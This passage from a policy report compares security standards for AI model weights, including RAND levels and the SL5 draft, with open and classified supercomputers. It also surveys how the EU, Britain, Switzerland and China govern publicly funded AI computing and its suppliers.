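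*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, but the case for the technology does not depend on the ranking. For a national laboratory, it would be most useful when a company wants to lend a model without trusting the laboratory's administrators. It would be less useful on an open supercomputer where researchers constantly run new programs, because somebody would have to approve each program before it could access the weights.

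### Open machines, classified machines and SL5

The table compares the SL5 draft with an open supercomputer that follows NIST's moderate baseline and draft overlay, and with a classified machine. The weapons laboratories do not publish their detailed security plans, so the classified column is based on general government practice and what is known about Venado, the Los Alamos machine that runs an OpenAI model.

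| Measure | Open supercomputer | Classified machine | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside connections | Internet access through the access zone | No connection to the wider internet | Only encrypted links to other SL5 sites |
| Outgoing data | Staff may inspect a copy while the original leaves | Isolation limits what can leave | Hardware limit for each weight enclave |
| Software | Researchers write and run their own | Cleared staff write and run their own | Only tested and signed code in enclaves |
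| Traffic between chips | Often unencrypted, on a private network | Mainly relies on secure rooms and cables | Encrypted |
| Building | Locks, guards and visitor records | Secure rooms with alarms, and shielding where needed | Shielded rooms and racks, two people always present |
| Staff | Checks chosen by the organisation | Government investigation and clearance | Private checks at five levels |
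| Suppliers | 12 general controls and enhancements | Officials can use secret intelligence to exclude a supplier | Adds flow-down, varied suppliers and chip tests |
| Who approves the site or system | A federal official | A federal official | The company's own security chief or site manager |

An open machine that meets the moderate baseline probably belongs near SL2 on RAND's scale. It has multi-factor login and a guarded building, but a project's members can usually copy their own weights anywhere. At SL3, RAND calls for critical updates on production systems within seven days, while the draft overlay for supercomputers has no such deadline. The unpatched servers that DOE's auditors found suggest that some laboratory systems would be hard to bring up to even SL2.

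In some ways, the SL5 draft is stricter than classified practice. Secure intelligence facilities need specially protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, while SL5 also requires them for encrypted traffic from an enclave. The draft is weaker where a company lacks the government's powers. An employer cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's foreign contacts, and the best government-certified encryption devices are available only to agencies and their contractors. It is also doubtful whether a company should certify its own buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question. At DOE, a federal employee has to accept the risk of running a contractor's computer, while an SL5 security chief would work for the company that wants the model finished.

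### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is cost. RAND's benchmark for SL4 alone includes a security team of about 100 people, and SL5 adds new buildings and custom hardware. The Task Force's draft doesn't include an estimate of the total. A company has little reason to spend more on security than a theft would cost it, even if the theft would do much greater harm to the public. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public funding for measures that companies can't justify commercially. Costs would be lower if companies applied SL5 only to their few most dangerous models.

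SL5 would also slow research. Engineers could not download a new software package from the internet or try a quick change inside an enclave, and a broken system might stay broken because nobody could connect an outside device to repair it. The draft reduces the burden by keeping less sensitive work outside the enclaves. That should help people who only need a model's answers, but not researchers who study the weights, who would have to work under the strictest rules every day.

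A third objection is that the draft may rule out training one model across several sites. Enclaves cannot connect to each other directly, and any data above the bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted disks. A courier carrying one terabyte between two sites every day would match an average connection of about 93 megabits a second, far above the slower limit in the earlier example. But the sites could exchange updates only once a day, while computers in an ordinary training run exchange them every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some types of training might tolerate daily exchanges, though they call this speculative. A company could avoid the problem by building one very large site, such as the 100,000-GPU centre Argonne is planning, but it would then depend on a single building's power and water.

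The objection that private vetting is too weak is harder to answer. A state with a billion dollars could recruit an employee who has no criminal record and sincere references. Requiring two people for sensitive actions helps, but the state might recruit both. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government may have to help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Nevo, who led the original RAND study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach SL5, involving several agencies, including DOE. DOE would be a sensible choice, since its weapons laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with clearances. But the laboratories have their own work to do, and companies might not want government staff to control access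 to their most valuable product.

A defence can be worthwhile even though no system may be able to keep out a state that is determined enough. If a theft takes two years instead of eleven seconds, and needs three recruited insiders instead of one stolen password, the state can attempt fewer thefts and has more chances of being caught. It would be a mistake, though, for a company to train or release a more dangerous model because its weights had been certified as safe.

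### Where AI companies stand

Companies reveal little about their current security. In *Security*, a talk that FAR.AI published in 2025, one of the Task Force's leaders said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. This practice would fail SL2. The speaker had to estimate companies' security levels because they were "not publicly stated anywhere".

Anthropic has published more about its security plans than about its current security level. In February 2026, it released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). The policy keeps the company's own "ASL-3" protections for its models and recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are levels on different scales. Recommending SL4 to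 the industry is a weaker step than promising to reach it by a certain date.

The policy comes with a public list of goals, including starting "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes Anthropic's description of its goals as "ambitious but achievable". By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had chosen two projects and begun work on them. It removed some details of its plans from the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check its progress.

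Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The Task Force says that being listed as a contributor does not mean endorsing the whole document, so the list is not evidence that either company has adopted the standard.

### Which level a shared research platform needs

The Genesis Mission's platform will hold everything from public climate data to companies' commercial models, so no single security level would suit all of it. SL5 would cut off the outside researchers the platform exists to serve, while SL2 would be too weak for anything valuable because it does not cover insiders. Thousands of people from other organisations have accounts on a shared supercomputer, and each of them has some of an insider's advantages.

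It is better to choose a level for each kind of model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly expect organisations to set different levels for their weights and their techniques. If a developer has published a model's weights, a laboratory gains nothing by keeping its copy secret, but it still has to prevent tampering. SL2 with good integrity checks is probably enough. Unpublished models that contain export-controlled designs or a partner's trade secrets need at least SL3.

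The most capable commercial models need security closer to SL4. A laboratory could keep the weights in a separate enclave and let researchers query the model without running their own programs on the computers that hold it. This would support much of the Mission's work, but not projects that need to retrain the model freely. A model that could automate AI research or help design weapons belongs on an isolated machine like Venado, with as much of SL5 as the laboratory can achieve.

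This would require changes to some existing machines. SL3 calls for storing weights on devices that no other organisation shares, but Lux shares its storage with Frontier and has many outside users. A company that wanted that level of protection for a model it trained on Lux would therefore need separate storage, and probably its own group of nodes.

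## How do other countries protect publicly funded AI computing?

The European Union (EU) has detailed laws about who may own, supply and use its largest AI machines, but they contain few technical security requirements. Britain relies more on advice, Switzerland's national centre sets many of its own rules, and China has pushed state-funded sites to replace foreign chips.

The EU buys supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body with national governments and private members. EuroHPC also supports "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer with help for researchers and companies. It is now planning AI gigafactories, each with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with more than 1,000 Intel GPUs. The Swiss National Supercomputing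 Centre (CSCS) runs Alps, which has 10,752 NVIDIA GPUs. China has a network of national supercomputing centres as well as state-funded data centres.

| | EU gigafactories | British AI Research Resource | Swiss Alps system | Chinese state-funded sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | A consortium, with EuroHPC owning a share in some cases | Universities, using public money | A public university, ETH Zurich | State bodies and state-backed companies |
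| Who may supply them | Companies that meet EU eligibility rules | Winners of public tenders | Winners of public tenders | Increasingly, Chinese chip makers |
| Who may use them | For the EU's share of time, people in the EU or associated countries | Mainly researchers and companies based in Britain | Researchers the centre approves | Mainly Chinese institutions |
| Security standard | Left largely to each site's agreement | National guidance and university policy | The centre's own policies | A compulsory national scheme with five levels |
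| Who checks | EuroHPC and a public governance body | The host university and its funder | Mainly the centre itself | Police and licensed assessors |

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the conditions for gigafactories. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, the participating governments at least match that, and a consortium pays the rest. If the equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could contribute €680 million and the governments the same, leaving €2.64 billion for the consortium. EuroHPC would either own 17% of the equipment for at least five years or buy computing time of the same value.

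Although the public share is small, it comes with considerable control. The organisation representing the consortium must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by people or companies established there. A public governance body must approve any move of critical assets outside the EU, any change of ultimate ownership that affects EU interests, and any access agreement with a foreign organisation that might raise security concerns. The US has no obvious equivalent controls on the $2.4 billion that companies promised to the Genesis Mission.

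Companies from outside the participating countries can join a consortium or supply equipment only if they meet conditions that protect the EU's security interests. In principle, these limits do not apply to companies from a country that has signed a cooperation agreement with the EU. EuroHPC as a whole, including its AI factories, is supposed to rely "as far as possible on a European supply chain" while still using the best components. These aims currently conflict because the leading AI processors come from American companies.

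The regulation is much vaguer about keeping intruders out. Security is one of the criteria for choosing a consortium, but the article on gigafactories names no security standard and sets no deadline for patches. The site's operator must send EuroHPC an audit report every January, but the article does not require the audit to cover security. Each site's hosting agreement could add these requirements, but without them a gigafactory could comply with the ownership rules and still have unpatched login nodes.

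### The EU's proposal on high-risk suppliers

A second measure would apply to suppliers far beyond EuroHPC. On 20 January 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, the new act would cover 18 sectors, including research. It would deal with "non-technical risk", the chance that a foreign government could use its influence over a supplier to disrupt a service, tamper with a product or steal data.

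Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) explains that the Commission, or a group of at least three member states, could request an EU-wide risk assessment. Under the original text, the Commission could then designate a whole country, which would make every supplier established in or controlled from that country "high-risk". It could also designate a single company. High-risk suppliers could lose access to public contracts and funding, and their customers might have to remove equipment already installed. Customers could also face limits on sending data abroad and, for the most serious violations, fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

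It is unclear how many supercomputing centres the act would cover. The 18 sectors come from an existing EU law, NIS2, which defines research organisations as bodies that do applied research for commercial purposes. It leaves out universities unless a member state includes them. The act might therefore cover a company's machine but exempt a larger one at a university.

The proposal is not yet law. By May, several governments had formal reservations about its most controversial part, how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and some had asked the Council's lawyers whether the act had a proper legal basis, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) notes that an adviser to the EU's top court had recently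 reaffirmed that national security belongs to the member states.

In late November, EU governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared economic retaliation from China. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they kept the power to ban individual companies' equipment. This account and the one in Le Monde Informatique both rely on Politico, so there is only one source for the change. The European Parliament could still try to restore the power. In April, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) described a provisional timetable in which Parliament's industry committee would vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March.

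### British guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development in 2023, together with agencies from the US and other countries. They cover the design, development, deployment and operation of an AI system. Under the guidelines, developers should, for example, assess their suppliers, record where data and models came from, and be ready to switch suppliers if one falls short. The guidelines are voluntary, but a funder could make them a condition of a grant.

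Advice to universities works in a similar way. The government's Trusted Research campaign, which NCSC helped to create, encourages academics to find out who a foreign partner is, who funds it and what else it might do with the results. A government team also advises universities on particular collaborations. The university usually makes the final decision, though it may have a financial interest in working with the partner.

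Some British rules are compulsory. Export controls apply to universities, and many foreign researchers need a security certificate before they can come to Britain to work on sensitive technologies. Citizens of the US, EU countries and several other allies are exempt, so this scheme depends on nationality, as DOE's does. But the certificate is tied to a visa, so a researcher who logs in to Isambard-AI from abroad would not need one. DOE's rules on foreign access, by contrast, also cover remote users.

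The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also strengthen its powers over suppliers by allowing ministers to issue binding directions on national security grounds. Hogan Lovells points out that the bill has no formal process for naming high-risk suppliers and leaves much of the detail to later regulations and codes of practice. Ministers could therefore act quickly against a new threat, but a university choosing a supplier for a machine meant to last six years would have little idea which companies ministers might object to.

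### What machine-learning users brought to Alps

Most of these laws and guidelines concern outsiders who might harm a machine. CSCS, one of the centres that cut off outside access during the 2020 attacks, has since had to deal with the harm its own users might do to others. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that staff at the centre have noticed since machine-learning researchers began using Alps in 2023.

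The most common worry is web traffic. Machine-learning researchers often need huge collections of text or images from the internet, and a supercomputer with a fast connection can download these so quickly that it overloads the websites. Companies that protect websites may then block the centre's internet addresses, which would affect every other scientist who uses the machine. Some website owners have also set traps that feed automated visitors endless useless pages.

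The datasets can also be dangerous. Many public image collections contain only links, because hosting the images carries more legal liability. Over time, some links stop working and others start leading to malware, so a researcher who downloads a well-known dataset today may get different files from those that earlier researchers used. This makes the usual advice to check a dataset's hash less useful, because the hash of a list of links stays the same even if every linked image is replaced.

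Schuppli and colleagues also worry about malicious model files and fake software packages, like those found on Hugging Face and PyPI. They consider machine-learning code an attractive target because it tends to run on powerful, well-connected computers. The centre has also caught people trying to run a program that defeats captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

CSCS responded by banning web crawling on Alps, as well as bulk downloads from sites that have not agreed to them. A firewall monitors all outgoing traffic and can block a suspicious source while staff investigate. The centre recommends container registries that scan for known flaws and teaches users about the risks of unverified models through a Slack channel and weekly drop-in sessions. It divides Alps into separate software-defined clusters for different communities, so machine-learning researchers have their own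 platform. NIST's overlay for supercomputers leaves guidance on this kind of sharing between separate groups for later.

The paper gives no figures for how often these problems occurred, and the captcha program is the only specific case of misuse it mentions. It is still useful because its authors run such a machine, and few centres publish anything similar. They concede that public centres have less money and fewer staff than commercial ones. They would prefer to stay neutral and leave ethical questions to other institutions, but found this impossible when the machine's safety was at stake.

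### China's move away from foreign chips

Chinese supercomputing centres had reason to distrust foreign suppliers well before the current AI boom. In 2015, the US government stopped Intel from selling processors to four of them, saying their machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. China's next record-breaking supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, used Chinese processors.

More recently, Chinese officials have said that American chips might spy on their owners or be open to sabotage. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor" that could track the chip's location or shut it down remotely. NVIDIA denied this. The regulator published no technical evidence, but the fear had some basis because members of Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location.

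That November, Reuters reported that China had ordered new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. According to its unnamed sources, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on projects further along case by case. It is hard to tell how much of the policy is about security, because it also helps Chinese chip makers and US export controls had already made the best American chips difficult to get.

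China's motives look much like those behind the US ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. Each government fears that the other could force a company to tamper with its products or cut off supplies, and each has an industry to protect. Yet China objects when others use this reasoning. In April 2026, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, criticised the EU's idea of non-technical risk as "highly subjective and arbitrary". The same criticism would apply to a ban on NVIDIA's chips based on unproven claims of backdoors.

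### Country of origin or tested properties?

An origin-based rule excludes a component because of where it comes from or who controls its manufacturer, while a property-based rule accepts any component that passes certain tests, such as whether it refuses to install unsigned firmware.

Origin is a reasonable concern when testing cannot rule out a threat, such as a hidden circuit in a processor or a harmful firmware update that the maker has not yet written. Buyers can also apply origin rules in minutes by checking a list of banned companies.

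But these rules do nothing about mistakes by trusted suppliers. AMI and Supermicro, whose firmware had flaws, are American companies and would have passed any US or EU test of origin. A company can also evade the rules by hiding who controls it or by selling its parts inside another company's product. And a rule that names a country invites that country to retaliate, which is apparently why EU governments gave up theirs.

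Origin rules are especially hard for Europe to apply consistently. The Commission's definition of non-technical risk could cover any country outside the EU, including the US, whose laws can compel American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Applying the definition strictly might exclude the companies that supply most of Europe's AI processors. Governments are unlikely to do this, so in practice the rule would depend on which countries they consider friendly. They may have good reasons to trust an ally more than a rival, but those reasons are political, and laboratory tests can't confirm them.

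The EU's proposal combines product testing with restrictions based on supplier origin, but gives priority to origin. It would expand the EU's voluntary product certification scheme but could bar high-risk suppliers from it, even if their products test well. These suppliers could ask the Commission for an exemption, which it might grant only if they accept outside audits.

It would be better to test every part that can be tested and consider origin mainly for parts that are both critical and impossible to verify. A laboratory could then refuse a server's management controller made by a company that a hostile government controls, but it would have less reason to refuse a cooling pump from the same country, as long as the pump had no network connection.

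### Joint research under incompatible rules

Suppose the materials scientist in Toronto, who was born in Shanghai, wants to train a model with colleagues in Munich and at Oak Ridge. On Frontier, the scientist counts as a Chinese national and must wait for a background check. At a European gigafactory, the EU's share of computing time is for people who live or work in the EU or an associated country, wherever they were born. Canada has been associated with part of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, since 2024, so the scientist should qualify. The colleague at Oak Ridge might not, because the US is not an associated country. The team may therefore have no machine that everyone can use on equal terms.

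Moving the data could be difficult too. If the EU adopts its proposal and applies the strictest measures to research computing, a European centre might have to stop colleagues in certain countries from processing its data remotely. US export rules could prevent the Oak Ridge team from sending some of its simulations to Europe. A European university that uses Huawei's products may also find it hard to accept a US government contract.

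Teams could get around some of this by having each site train on its own data and share only the resulting weights, provided that export rules allow it and the weights do not reveal the data. This takes more computing and staff time, and the model may be worse than one trained on all the data together. Partners could also agree to follow the strictest rule on each point, but then a colleague excluded by one country would be excluded from the whole project.

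Allied governments would find it much easier to share technical evidence than to agree on which countries and people to trust. A file's hash is the same everywhere, and a European centre can check a GPU's attestation report without asking an American official. Governments could also agree to accept one another's tests of firmware and containers, so that each centre wouldn't have to repeat them. But each country bases its vetting partly on secret intelligence, and a background check in one country is unlikely to satisfy officials in another.
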